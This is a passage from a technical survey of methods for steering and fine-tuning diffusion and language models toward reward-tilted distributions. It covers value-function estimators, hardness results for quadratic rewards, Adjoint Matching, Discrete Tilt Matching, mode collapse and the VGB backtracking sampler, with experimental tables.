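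Full rollouts are also slow. With 50 denoising steps and ten rollouts from each state, a sampler would need about 12,000 extra network evaluations for one image. The practical version of DOIT takes M random first steps and predicts a clean output from each, reusing the network evaluation that the sampler has already made at x. Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, with a predicted aesthetic score as the reward:

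| Sampler | Mean aesthetic score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.37 | 1.26 |
| DOIT, predicted outputs | 6.73 | 1.71 |
| DOIT, full rollouts | 6.71 | 39.58 |

The shortcut did not lower the average score. This is only weak evidence that it estimates h well, because a sampler can raise the score without matching the tilted distribution, and both versions multiplied the estimated correction by six. The convergence proof covers only full rollouts.

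Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, identify a bias that affects all such estimators. The guidance is the gradient of the logarithm of an average, and a finite sample generally gives a biased estimate of it even when the estimates of h and ∇h are each unbiased. In DOIT with M = 1, for example, the weight exp(r/β) cancels between numerator and denominator unless the floor takes effect, leaving a random push that is zero on average and does not depend on the reward.

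Differentiating through the samples can avoid the bias in special cases. For Gaussian outputs with a linear reward, changing x shifts every sampled outcome equally, so even one sample gives the exact gradient. Takakura and colleagues found that DOIT's estimator has a large bias on this same problem. In other cases, the bias of differentiated estimates distorts the steered distribution, as a later section explains.

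Their own method drops the logarithm and steers along σ²∇E[r | x]/β. A finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of this term, but it follows the gradient of the plain expected reward, so the Jensen gap returns and the output is not the tilted distribution. With exact gradients, the method still guarantees that the penalised objective never falls below that of the base model, because the path KL penalty equals exactly half of the gain in expected reward.

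### Hard cases

The estimators above all become inaccurate or expensive in some situations, and complexity theory shows that no clever replacement can work in every case. Suppose a base model writes n random bits, and the reward is 1 if the bits satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. Then

h(s) = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · (the fraction of completions of s that satisfy the formula).

Anyone who could compute h exactly could count the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. When β = 1/n, even a rough estimate of h is this hard to compute, because a single solution among the 2ⁿ strings adds about (e/2)ⁿ to h at the start. For a long formula, an estimate within a factor of two would therefore be enough to tell whether any solution exists.

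The reward here is a complicated logical test, but *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) shows that very simple rewards can be just as hard. In its setup, the sampler has the exact score of the base model at every noise level, the reward has the form r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, and β = 1. The difficulty depends on the sign of A and on its rank, the number of independent directions that affect the quadratic term.

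| Reward | Sampling from the tilted distribution |
|---|---|
| Linear (A = 0) | Efficient |
| Positive quadratic, fixed low rank | Efficient if A is not too large |
| Positive quadratic, any rank | Intractable in general |
| Negative quadratic, even of rank one | Intractable in general if the entries of A can be exponentially large |

"Intractable" here assumes the standard conjecture that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

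For a linear reward bᵀx, there is an exact formula for the steered score. If the noisy state is √(1−σ²)·X + σ·(Gaussian noise), where X is a clean output, then

tilted score at x = b/√(1−σ²) + base score at ( x + σ²b/√(1−σ²) ).

The sampler runs the frozen network at a shifted input and adds a constant vector. It doesn't need a separate estimate of h, because a linear tilt only shifts a Gaussian, as in the derivation of the steered drift.

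A positive quadratic reward reduces to the linear case through the identity

exp(½|Lx|²) = average of exp(zᵀLx) over standard Gaussian vectors z.

The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. Moitra and colleagues estimate the mixture weights on a grid of z values, draw one z, and then run the linear sampler. The grid has as many dimensions as the rank, so its size grows exponentially with the rank. For a negative quadratic, the corresponding identity has complex exponentials in place of the positive weights. Because these can cancel one another, the identity does not give a mixture to sample from.

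The proof for the negative case uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the base model assign each number a sign, +1 or −1, by a fair coin toss, and let S be the signed sum. The reward is −(d + 5)S². A perfect split has S = 0 and reward 0, while any other assignment has reward at most −(d + 5). There are only 2^d assignments, so if a perfect split exists, perfect splits have more than 99% of the tilted probability, and an efficient sampler would find one almost immediately. Since the base model only tosses fair coins, all the difficulty comes from the tilt.

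Negative quadratic rewards are common in practice. Restoring an image x from a blurred photograph y, for example, uses the reward −|Mx − y|²/(2σ²), where M is the blur and σ is the measurement noise. The theorem rules out a method that works for every base model and every such reward, but particular families can still be easy. Moitra and colleagues cite earlier algorithms that work when the measurement noise is small enough or when the base distribution has a suitable shape. They leave open whether the rank-one case stays hard when the running time may grow with the size of A.

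### The same difficulty during fine-tuning

These results also apply to fine-tuning. If a training method could quickly turn any base model and quadratic reward into a network that samples from the tilted distribution, training the network and running it once would solve the partition problem. The hard part is finding the weights, even when a tiny network would be enough. For a list with one perfect split, a tiny network that outputs the split and its mirror image would be nearly optimal, but training would have to find that split.

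Fine-tuning often uses the same value estimators as steering. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for diffusion models needs values along the denoising path and commonly estimates them from rollouts. Meta Flow Maps can also supply the training signal for fine-tuning.

Rare rewards are an obstacle for fine-tuning too. If one output in 1,000 succeeds, 94% of training batches of 64 outputs contain no success, and those batches provide no information about how to earn the reward. If training makes progress, successes become more common because the rollouts come from the updated model. Once it succeeds 10% of the time, only about one batch in 850 lacks a success. A frozen base model still succeeds only once in 1,000 outputs, so a steered sampler that estimates h from plain rollouts faces those odds for every new output.

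## How fine-tuning writes the value function into the weights

A fine-tuned model needs value estimates only during training, if at all. At the exact optimum, its weights encode the correction that steering adds to the frozen model, which is V(s·v)/β in a language model's logits or σ²∇log h in a diffusion model's drift. Training has to make the network compute this correction from the current state alone. Maximising J does this because, by the shortfall identity, it minimises KL(π‖p*). This is why Blondel and colleagues describe KL-penalised reinforcement learning as distillation.

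### How accurate the copy has to be

Blondel and colleagues also bound the error of the copy. Let ε be the largest difference between the network's logits and the exact ones, over every prefix and every token. For responses of at most T tokens,

KL(π‖p*) ≤ 2Tε,

and the same bound holds for KL(p*‖π). To see why, note that changing every logit by at most ε changes the logarithm of the softmax total by at most ε. Each token's log probability therefore changes by at most 2ε, and there are at most T tokens.

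With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20, which is too large to be useful. A second-order expansion gives a much tighter bound for small errors. At each token, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit error under some intermediate distribution, so it is at most ε²/2. The total is then at most Tε²/2, or 0.05 in this example, so no event's probability can be wrong by more than 16 percentage points. Since the logits contain V/β, a logit error of 0.01 corresponds to a value error of 0.001 when β = 0.1.

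Both bounds use the worst error over all prefixes, including those that training never visits, and nobody can measure this error for a real model. Blondel and colleagues show that some transformer can make ε as small as desired, but their construction needs internal vectors that grow with the vocabulary. It also doesn't establish whether training would find the right weights.

### Policy gradients on whole outputs

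The most common training method draws an output y from the current model, computes its penalised reward

R(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y)/p(y) ),

and moves the weights along (R(y) − baseline)·∇log π(y). The baseline is usually an average reward. Averaged over many outputs, this step follows the gradient of J.

Substituting the formula for p* gives R(y) = β·log Z + β·log(p*(y)/π(y)). The method therefore makes an output more likely if its probability under the current model is lower than under p*, and less likely if it is higher. At the optimum, every output has the same penalised reward. In the earlier toy model with β = 1, outputs A, B and C have raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but under the tilted probabilities each has a penalised reward of 0.684.

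A least-squares regression gives the same average direction. It fits the log-ratio log(π(y)/p(y)) to r(y)/β − log Z on outputs from the current model. The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens, but the target is a single number, so training can separate the tokens' contributions only by comparing many outputs. If training succeeds, each token's term in the sum equals the change in V/β that the token causes.

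Learning from one number per output can be slow. *DOHF* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested FlowGRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow models, on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects and arrangements described in the prompt. FlowGRPO scored 35.9% after 2,000 iterations and 45.7% after 9,000.

DEFT (Denker et al., 2024) uses the constant penalised reward differently. It trains an auxiliary network to supply the h-correction for a diffusion model, for example to reconstruct an image from a measurement. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that one of its training objectives is a "log-variance" loss, which measures how much r/β minus the path's log likelihood ratio varies across paths. At the optimum, this variance is zero for paths with the same start. DEFT leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so it is a trained form of steering despite having "fine-tuning" in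 its name.

### Adjoint Matching

A differentiable reward provides more information than a score, because its gradient shows how to change the output to improve it. One can run the diffusion sampler and differentiate the whole objective through every step, but this takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. Another approach reweights sampled paths to resemble the optimal ones, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid both problems with Adjoint Matching, which repeats three steps:

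1. Run the current model with the memoryless noise schedule and record its path.
2. Start with g = ∇r(X₁)/β at the finished image and carry it backwards along the path, using g_{t−dt} = g_t + dt·(∇b)ᵀg_t. Here ∇b is the matrix of derivatives of the base model's drift.
3. Adjust the weights so that the push u at each recorded state moves towards σg, with squared error as the loss.

g_t is the gradient of r(X₁)/β with respect to the state at time t, computed along one path under the base dynamics with the noise held fixed. ∇log h is the average of g_t over base paths weighted by exp(r/β), which equals the unweighted average over optimally steered paths. If the model is already optimal, the targets from its own paths therefore average to σ∇log h, and the regression leaves the model unchanged. The paper proves that the optimal model is the only stationary point of the expected loss.

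The backward step leaves out the derivatives of the learned push. Those terms average to zero at the optimum, so omitting them doesn't change the solution. It also saves computation and can reduce noise. For Brownian motion with a linear reward, the base drift is zero and g equals c along every path, so a single path gives the exact correction.

The main experiment fine-tuned a text-to-image model on ImageReward, a learned preference score, and evaluated it with other measures. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

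| Model, sampled without noise | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| DRaFT-1, no KL penalty | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |

DRaFT-1 follows the reward gradient directly and relies on early stopping to stay near the base model. It reaches almost the same preference score as the stronger Adjoint Matching run, but with much less diversity. Some loss of diversity is correct, because the tilted distribution p* usually narrows as β falls. The experiment doesn't measure the diversity of p*, so it can't separate this narrowing from a failure to reproduce p*.

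Having a single stationary point doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, prove convergence for a related method. They treat each denoising step as a Gaussian with fixed variance and choose its mean. The best shift of the mean depends on the value gradient at the point the shift leads to, so the shift appears on both sides of an equation. Their algorithm substitutes the current guess into one side to compute a better one.

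Let L be the largest rate at which the next step's value gradient changes. For a given next-step value function, each iteration multiplies the error by at most σ²L/β. If this factor is 0.5, ten iterations reduce the error about a thousandfold. The proof holds only when β is large enough to keep this factor below 1, so it covers cautious fine-tuning better than aggressive reward maximisation. It also assumes a smooth reward and a smooth base model. With finite steps, the method converges to the best sampler with Gaussian steps, which generally differs from the exact h-transform.

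### Learning from a steered sampler

Policy distillation trains a network to imitate a steered sampler. In the simplest version, developers generate steered outputs and train on them as ordinary data. This minimises KL(p_s‖π), where p_s is the steered sampler's output distribution. Reinforcement learning uses a KL divergence with the arguments in the opposite order, but both methods have the same target, p*, if steering is exact.

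When steering is inexact, distillation copies its errors. Policy gradients can avoid this because they score finished outputs with the actual reward.

For diffusion models, the network can learn from every step by regressing on the steered drift. By Girsanov's theorem, if both processes have the same noise level and starting distribution,

KL(P_s‖P_π) = ½ E_s ∫ |u_s − u_π|² dt,

so the squared error along steered paths measures the divergence between path distributions exactly.

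*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* constructs drift targets without running a steered sampler. Its one-step posterior sampler produces clean outputs for a noisy state x, each with weight w = exp(r/β). The value gradient is the ratio E[∇w]/E[w], and estimating a ratio from a finite sample introduces bias. The paper removes the division by requiring

E[ w·Δ − (σ²/2)·∇w ] = 0,

where Δ is the fine-tuned model's change to the velocity. Both terms have unbiased estimates, so the method can train with even one posterior sample per state. The states can come from adding noise to real data, which avoids simulating the model during training.

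On a two-dimensional mixture with a known target, fine-tuning reduced a measure of distance from the target from 2.49 to 0.20. Steering the same base model with 128 posterior samples per step reduced it to 0.29 or 0.51, depending on the gradient estimator.

### Many small tilts

One could also draw outputs from the base model, weight them by exp(r/β), and train on the weighted set. This is impractical when the tilt is strong. If one output in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a set of 10,000 contains about ten successes. With β = 0.1, those ten carry 96% of the weight, so a network trained on the set may learn little beyond those ten outputs.

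*Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tilt into small steps. Each round weights outputs of the current model by exp(δr), trains on them, and draws new outputs from the updated model. In the example, ten exact rounds with δ = 1 give the same tilt as β = 0.1. The share of successes rises to 13% after five rounds, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. Later rounds therefore contain many different successes, if the network has generalised from the few in the first rounds.

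Discrete Tilt Matching fine-tunes masked diffusion language models, which can reveal the same text in many orders. Policy gradients need the probability of the whole text, which sums over exponentially many orders, but Discrete Tilt Matching needs only the token probabilities at masked positions. It takes a finished text, masks some positions, and trains the network to predict the missing tokens, weighting the loss by exp(δr). The predictions that minimize this loss are exactly those of the slightly tilted model.

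When δ is small, most of this training reinforces predictions the model already makes, and noise in the sampled tokens can obscure the effect of the reward. The paper therefore mixes the current model's prediction into the target. For a text with weight 1.1, the target is 91% the current prediction and 9% the sampled token. This doesn't change the optimum, and it reduces gradient noise when δ is small enough.

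Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with SPG, the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline in their tests. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The table gives accuracy in percent for responses of 256 tokens:

| Test | Base model | SPG | Discrete Tilt Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
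| Countdown | 16.8 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K word problems | 77.2 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

They suggest that better local predictions help most on structured puzzles, and lead less directly to the long, coherent arguments that mathematics requires.

### Relearning the h-correction as the model changes

DOHF also learns from an improving model, but it estimates the h-correction explicitly. It applies the DOIT estimator described earlier to the current model, with a score w between 0 and 1 as the weight. The network then regresses its velocity on

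v_old + ((1 − t)/t) · ∇log ĥ.

Guo and colleagues tested DOHF on a distribution with two clusters, one of which held 1% of the probability. The weight was the probability that a point belonged to the small cluster, so the exact target was that cluster alone, centred at (−1, −1). After 200 updates, all DOHF samples were in the small cluster, with their mean at (−0.82, −0.88). With a guidance network trained only on the frozen model's outputs, 14.9% of samples were in that cluster after 2,000 updates.

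The paper also explains why a related method, DiffusionNFT, learns slowly when rewards are rare. DiffusionNFT never estimates h, and at its optimum it applies only 2h/κ times the exact correction, where κ is a fixed setting. With κ = 1 and h = 0.01, it applies 2% of the exact correction.

DOHF raised the GenEval score of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 41.4% to 62.5%, with both models using the same kind of prompt guidance. GenEval was not part of the training reward. The average difference between images for the same prompt fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

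DOHF's target changes during training. Each exact round multiplies the current distribution by w, so k rounds give w^k·p. If w is proportional to exp(r/β), this is the tilted distribution for penalty strength β/k. The effective penalty therefore weakens as training continues, and a developer has to stop at the right time to reach a particular tilt. This effect is barely visible in the two-cluster test because w is close to 1 throughout most of the small cluster.

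Another problem appeared in a test with 12 × 12 tables of whole numbers, where the weight favoured tables with prescribed row and column totals. When the model that generated the training samples gradually followed the trained one, the outputs collapsed to nearly identical tables. Exact tilting would not cause this, because all tables with the correct totals have the same weight and so keep their relative probabilities. Later rounds probably reinforced tables that had become overrepresented by chance. Guo and colleagues avoided the collapse by always sampling from the base model, so the target was also tilted only once.

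### Why training loses modes

A mode is a group of similar outputs with high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. The tilted distribution can have many modes, and a fine-tuned model may lose some of them. The objective imposes only a small cost for this. If a model drops outputs that have total probability m under p* and keeps the others in their correct proportions, its shortfall is

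β · KL(π‖p*) = β · log( 1/(1 − m) ).

With β = 0.1, losing half of the tilted distribution's probability mass lowers the objective by 0.07, and losing 99% lowers it by 0.46. The reversed divergence, KL(p*‖π), would be infinite in both cases.

This asymmetry matters when the network can't represent p*. Suppose p* has two equal clusters, centered at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, but the model can produce only a single Gaussian.

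| Model | KL(π‖p*), as in reinforcement learning | KL(p*‖π), as in training on samples |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one cluster, variance 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Covers both clusters, variance 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reinforcement learning yields the model that covers one cluster, while training on samples from p* yields the broad one, which also produces many points in the empty region between the clusters. Large networks are far more flexible than a single Gaussian, but developers often restrict how the networks' weights can change. For example, Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both use LoRA, which limits each weight update to a low-rank matrix.

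Even a flexible network can't learn from outputs that never appear in training. Other training errors build up from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues found that this buildup made very small tilts work less well on Countdown.

One reply to this account of lost modes is that the direction of the divergence doesn't matter at the exact optimum. Both divergences are zero only when π equals p*, so a flexible, fully trained model would keep every mode of the tilted distribution. Low variety may then come from p* itself, because tilting preserves the base model's preferences among equally good answers and, at low β, greatly magnifies small differences in reward. To restore variety in these cases, the developer has to change the reward, the penalty or the base model, because better optimisation won't help.

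Chen and colleagues separated the two causes by keeping the target fixed and changing the training method on a maze task whose reward favoured routes far from the centre. Small tilts with the mixed target kept a wide range of routes. With the same amount of computation, larger tilts or training without the mixed target concentrated the outputs on a few nearly identical paths, so the collapse came from the training procedure.

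Average accuracy can hide such a loss. On Countdown problems that require multiplication or division, the base model was correct 1.95% of the time. Discrete Tilt Matching raised this to 2.78%, while SPG lowered it to zero, even though SPG greatly improved accuracy on Countdown overall.

### Training without the KL penalty

Some developers train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Without that penalty, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every distribution over correct answers is optimal. The base model conditioned on success is one solution, and a model that always writes the same correct answer is another. The training procedure determines which solution the model approaches.

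Plain policy gradients tend to favour answers that are already common. In a model with one adjustable logit per answer, the gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The more common of two correct answers therefore gains faster, although both earn the same reward. Suppose the two correct answers start with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with 0.7. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, very small exact gradient steps have changed the odds between the correct answers from 2:1 to about 14:1. Both conditioning the base model on success and the optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the odds at 2:1.

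The log-ratio identity still applies to the resulting model, which is the exact tilt of the base model by its implicit reward, β·log(π/p). The developer can choose any β for this calculation because training no longer sets one. With β = 0.1, the more common correct answer has an implicit reward 0.20 higher than the other correct answer, even though both received the same test score. Steering the base model with these log-ratios would reproduce this preference.

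## How value errors build up over a long text, and how backtracking limits them

A steered language model uses its value estimate at every token, so over a text of 1,000 tokens an error can act 1,000 times. Write ĥ(s) for the estimate of h(s), and suppose that at every partial text s it is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth:

1/(1 + ε) ≤ ĥ(s)/h(s) ≤ 1 + ε.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that token-by-token steering can turn even a small ε into a large error in the distribution of finished texts. They call this error amplification and propose a sampler that limits it by sometimes deleting the last token it wrote.

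### A small bias at every token

The paper's simplest example is a model that writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability. A text has weight 1 if it contains no c and weight 0 otherwise, so the target is the uniform distribution over texts made only of a and b. After a prefix without c, with k letters still to write, the true value h is (2/3)^k. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise.

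The steered sampler correctly avoids c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of ½. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.524. Over H letters, the average number of a's is too high by 0.024·H, while its standard deviation is only about ½√H. The excess relative to this random variation grows in proportion to ε√H. The error in the output distribution grows at the same rate until it approaches its maximum of 1:

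| Letters | Average excess of a's | Standard deviation | Largest error in the probability of any event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 letters, about half of the target's texts contain at most 5,000 a's. The sampler gives each of these texts at most about 1/85,000 of its correct probability.

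An error of a factor of 1 + ε in h shifts a logit by at most log(1 + ε), so Blondel and colleagues' bound limits the accumulated KL divergence from the target to 2H·log(1 + ε).

### An estimate that is one token late

In another example, steering has no effect even though the estimate is always within a factor of 1.86 of the correct value. The base model writes H tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s and β = 1/H, so every 1 multiplies the weight by e. Exact steering would write 1 with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73. The estimate gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one token shorter, so both options for the next token get the same estimate and remain equally likely.

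Both candidates for the next token now receive the same score, so the steered model is identical to the base model. Its average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and its penalised objective J is 0.50 instead of 0.62.

The late estimate is still useful. The scores for the following token are lower after a 0 than after a 1, so they can be used to tell whether the previous choice was good. A sampler that only moves forwards can't use this information to change that choice.

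### Rejecting whole texts or single tokens

Rejection sampling on whole texts avoids both failures because it uses only the final reward. In the three-letter example, it needs to draw (3/2)^H texts on average, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ when each text has 100 letters. Rejection sampling at each letter with exact values needs to draw about 150 letters in total for a text of that length.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method using only final rewards can avoid computation on this scale in general. They take a base model that produces 2^H strings with equal probability, and give a random fraction 10/C of the strings reward 1 and the rest reward 0. With β = 1/log C, the tilted distribution puts about 91% of its probability on the strings with reward 1. A sampler that checks at most C/40 strings has at most a one in four chance of finding one of them. Until it does, its results are identical to those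 from a problem where every reward is 0.

### Estimates that satisfy the averaging property

Value errors don't build up if the estimate ĥ at every partial text equals its average one token later, as h does. Rohatgi and colleagues call such an estimate consistent. It is the exact h-function for a different reward that gives each finished text y the weight ĥ(y). By the same cancellation as in the proof of the h-transform, steering produces y with probability p(y)·ĥ(y)/ĥ(s₀). This differs from the correct probability by at most a factor of (1 + ε)², however long the text is.

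The paper's theorem limits the error in any event's probability to √(2·log(1 + ε)), which is 0.44 for ε = 0.1. Working directly from the probability ratios gives a much tighter limit of ε/(2 + ε), or 0.048.

The estimate in the three-letter example is inconsistent. Each error disappears when the next letter arrives, so the estimate can favour *a* at every letter and still stay within 10% of the truth. A consistent estimate that favoured *a* as strongly would have to carry its errors forward, and after 100 *a*'s in a row it would be about 105 times too high.

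The implicit values of a fine-tuned model, π(s)/p(s), are always consistent, but a separately trained network's values usually aren't, because regression fits each prefix's value without enforcing the averaging property. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why Zhixuan Liu and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that values read from a fine-tuned model guide individual tokens better than values from a separate network.

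This is only limited support for fine-tuning. Suppose training produces a model that writes a with probability 0.524 at every letter. Its implicit values are consistent, yet its outputs have the same distribution as those of the badly steered sampler. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the implicit values of long prefixes are far outside the 10% range. Small errors in next-token probabilities can also build up in a fine-tuned model. Consistency ensures that sampling adds no further error to the implicit values, but training still has to make those values accurate for whole prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder than training a separate value network.

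### A sampler that can go back

Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats partial texts as the nodes of a tree. The parent of a text is the same text without its last token, and its children are the texts with one more token. The sampler starts from the empty text and repeats three steps:

1. With probability ½, stay at the current text s and skip the other two steps.
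2. Otherwise, give the parent the weight ĥ(s) and each child s·v the weight p(v | s)·ĥ(s·v).
3. Move to the parent or to one of the children, with probability proportional to these weights.

The empty text has no parent. The walk can only move backwards from a complete text, because it has no children. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps and restarts if the text is incomplete. The pauses in step 1 are needed because a walk that always moved would alternate between even and odd lengths, so its probability distribution would never converge.

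If the values are exact, the children's weights add up to the parent's weight, h(s), so the sampler is equally likely to move forwards or backwards. With inexact values, it tends to go back from prefixes whose continuations look worse than the prefix did. In the late-estimate example, the sampler in the middle of the text moves backwards with probability 0.65 if the last token is 0, and 0.41 if it is 1. It thus uses the late scores to remove bad tokens.

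We can show that the final distribution is right by multiplying all the weights at s by p(s), the base model's probability of starting a text with s, which doesn't change the sampler's choices. The link between any text s and its parent then has the same weight, p(s)·ĥ(s), from either end. When a random walk chooses among links with such symmetric weights, its long-run probability of being at a node is proportional to the total weight of that node's links. At these probabilities, the walk is equally likely to cross a given link in either direction, so the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next.

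A complete text y has only one link, with weight p(y)·ĥ(y). If the final rewards are exact, this weight equals p(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so in the long run the walk visits complete texts in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution, even if the values of unfinished texts are wrong. Those values affect how often the walk visits complete texts and how long it takes to settle. A sampler with imperfect values can match an ideally fine-tuned model, but it needs more steps.

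In the earlier two-token example, scoring the first token as if it were a finished text gave a weight of 9 to b and 1 to a, which raised the share of texts ending in b from the correct 0.66 to 0.78. With the same bad scores, the links from the empty text have weights 0.8 and 1.8, and the links to aa, ab, ba and bb have weights 0.72, 0.72, 0.10 and 0.90. In the long run, VGB is at a complete text 24% of the time, and 1.62/2.44 = 0.66 of those visits are to texts ending in b, which is the correct share.

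VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to sample solutions to combinatorial problems using only rough counts of the complete solutions each partial solution could lead to. The h-function is a weighted version of such a count.

### How many steps the guarantee requires

Rohatgi and colleagues analyze VGB when the final rewards are exact and every other value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. They prove that VGB then needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its distribution over complete texts close to the target. More steps reduce the remaining error exponentially, and ε doesn't have to shrink as texts get longer.

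The H² arises because, with exact values, the text's length follows an unbiased random walk between 0 and H, which takes on the order of H² steps to cover that distance. The proof also has to show that the walk doesn't get stuck in one branch of the tree. If the values are roughly right, the texts of each length have about the same total weight, both overall and within a branch. The link that leads out of a branch therefore has at least on the order of 1/H of the branch's weight, so the walk can't stay trapped there for long.

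The final text is complete with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Restarting the walk until the text is complete raises the total to the order of H³ steps, but making the walk pause longer at complete texts reduces this to the order of H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million, while token-by-token steering takes 1,000 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind can't improve on H².

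If a learned model supplies the final rewards, no sampler can remove that model's errors. VGB then converges to the distribution tilted by the learned rewards. If the final weights from these rewards are within a factor of 1 + ε′ of the correct weights, each text's probability under this distribution is within a factor of (1 + ε′)² of the correct probability, whatever the text's length.

Another theorem requires the values to be accurate only on average. For prefixes s of each length, drawn from the target p*, the condition is

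E[ ĥ(s)/h(s) ] ≤ 1 + ε and E[ h(s)/ĥ(s) ] ≤ 1 + ε.

Some branches can now have very wrong values, so the walk may take extremely long to settle over the whole tree. The proof shows only that it settles over the part of the tree that holds most of p*'s probability. On the order of H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps are enough to give each text at least a fraction δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its correct probability, except for a set of texts whose total probability under p* is at most δ.

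This guarantee is much weaker than closeness to the target. With H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, a text could still be 58,000 times too rare, and the theorem requires around 10¹⁴ steps. The guarantee still matters because both numbers grow only as powers of the length, whereas token-by-token steering can make typical texts too rare by a factor that grows exponentially with length. For a pass/fail reward, one can draw enough VGB samples to make up for the lost probability and keep one that passes, which gives nearly the same success rate as p*.

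### Value errors that no sampler can overcome

Training usually guarantees less than either theorem assumes. Regression on the base model's completions keeps the average squared error in h small over prefixes that the base model generates. Rohatgi and colleagues construct examples in which an h that meets only weaker conditions of this kind gives a sampler almost no useful guidance.

In one example, the base model writes H random bits, and only texts whose first half is all zeros have any weight. One hidden continuation of those zeros has half of the tilted probability. An estimate that ignores this continuation has an average relative error under the base model of only 2^(−H/2), about one in a million for 40 bits, because the base model almost never writes the initial zeros. But the estimate gives no information about which continuation this is.

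Small absolute error isn't enough either. Suppose a single secret string has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. In the first half of the string, h is never above 2^(−H/2), so an estimate of zero there is almost exactly right, but a sampler using it would have to guess half the string before getting any guidance. If the absolute error is at most ε·Z everywhere, adding ε·Z to all the estimates makes them satisfy the average-case condition with 2ε in place of ε, but this requires knowing Z.

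Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small mean squared error in V = β·log h, under both the base model and the target, is not enough for a sampler that cannot check the true final rewards. The estimate can be accurate on prefixes that are likely under these two distributions and still assign high values to many wrong prefixes that are rare under both. A sampler that follows the estimate can easily reach those wrong prefixes.

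They leave open when ordinary training produces values good enough for their theorems.

### Tests with trained values

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it reaches a complete text. This saves time but gives up the long-run guarantee, and they acknowledge that it can bias the output. In the two-token example with the bad scores, stopping early gives texts ending in b a share of 0.72, which is closer to the correct 0.66 than the 0.78 from token-by-token steering.

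The experiments used the three-letter task at lengths of 5 to 10, with value networks trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 completions. Both samplers had access to the exact final rewards. VGB's output distribution was consistently closer to the target in KL divergence than the other sampler's, and its advantage grew with length. With plenty of training data, VGB's step count grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but with little data it could grow considerably faster.

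In the parity task, value estimates come late because of how neural networks learn. The base model writes bits in blocks of four or five. All but the last bit of a block are random, and the last is 1 if the others contain an odd number of 1s. A text succeeds if every block ends in 0. The last random bit determines whether a block succeeds, but judging it at that point requires computing the parity, which neural networks learn slowly. After the next bit is written, judging the block only requires reading whether that bit is 0.

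During much of training, the value network could therefore recognise a failed block only after the failure. A token-by-token sampler with such a network gets each block right half the time, so it completes ten blocks about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB can backtrack after a failure. It found successful texts in fewer attempts and less wall-clock time than token-by-token steering, and the gap in time widened with length.

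The balanced-brackets experiment used a small transformer trained on strings of 32 round and square brackets, 80% of them square. The transformer had to complete an unusual prefix of 16 round brackets, which it did correctly only 2.8% of the time. Each sampler used the same value networks, trained on 10,000 completions, and had no access to the true rewards. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per sampler. For the block methods, the step count is the number of candidate tokens drawn.

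| Sampler | Steps per text | Correct (%) | Distinct correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9 | 70 |
| Random choice by value among 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3 | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
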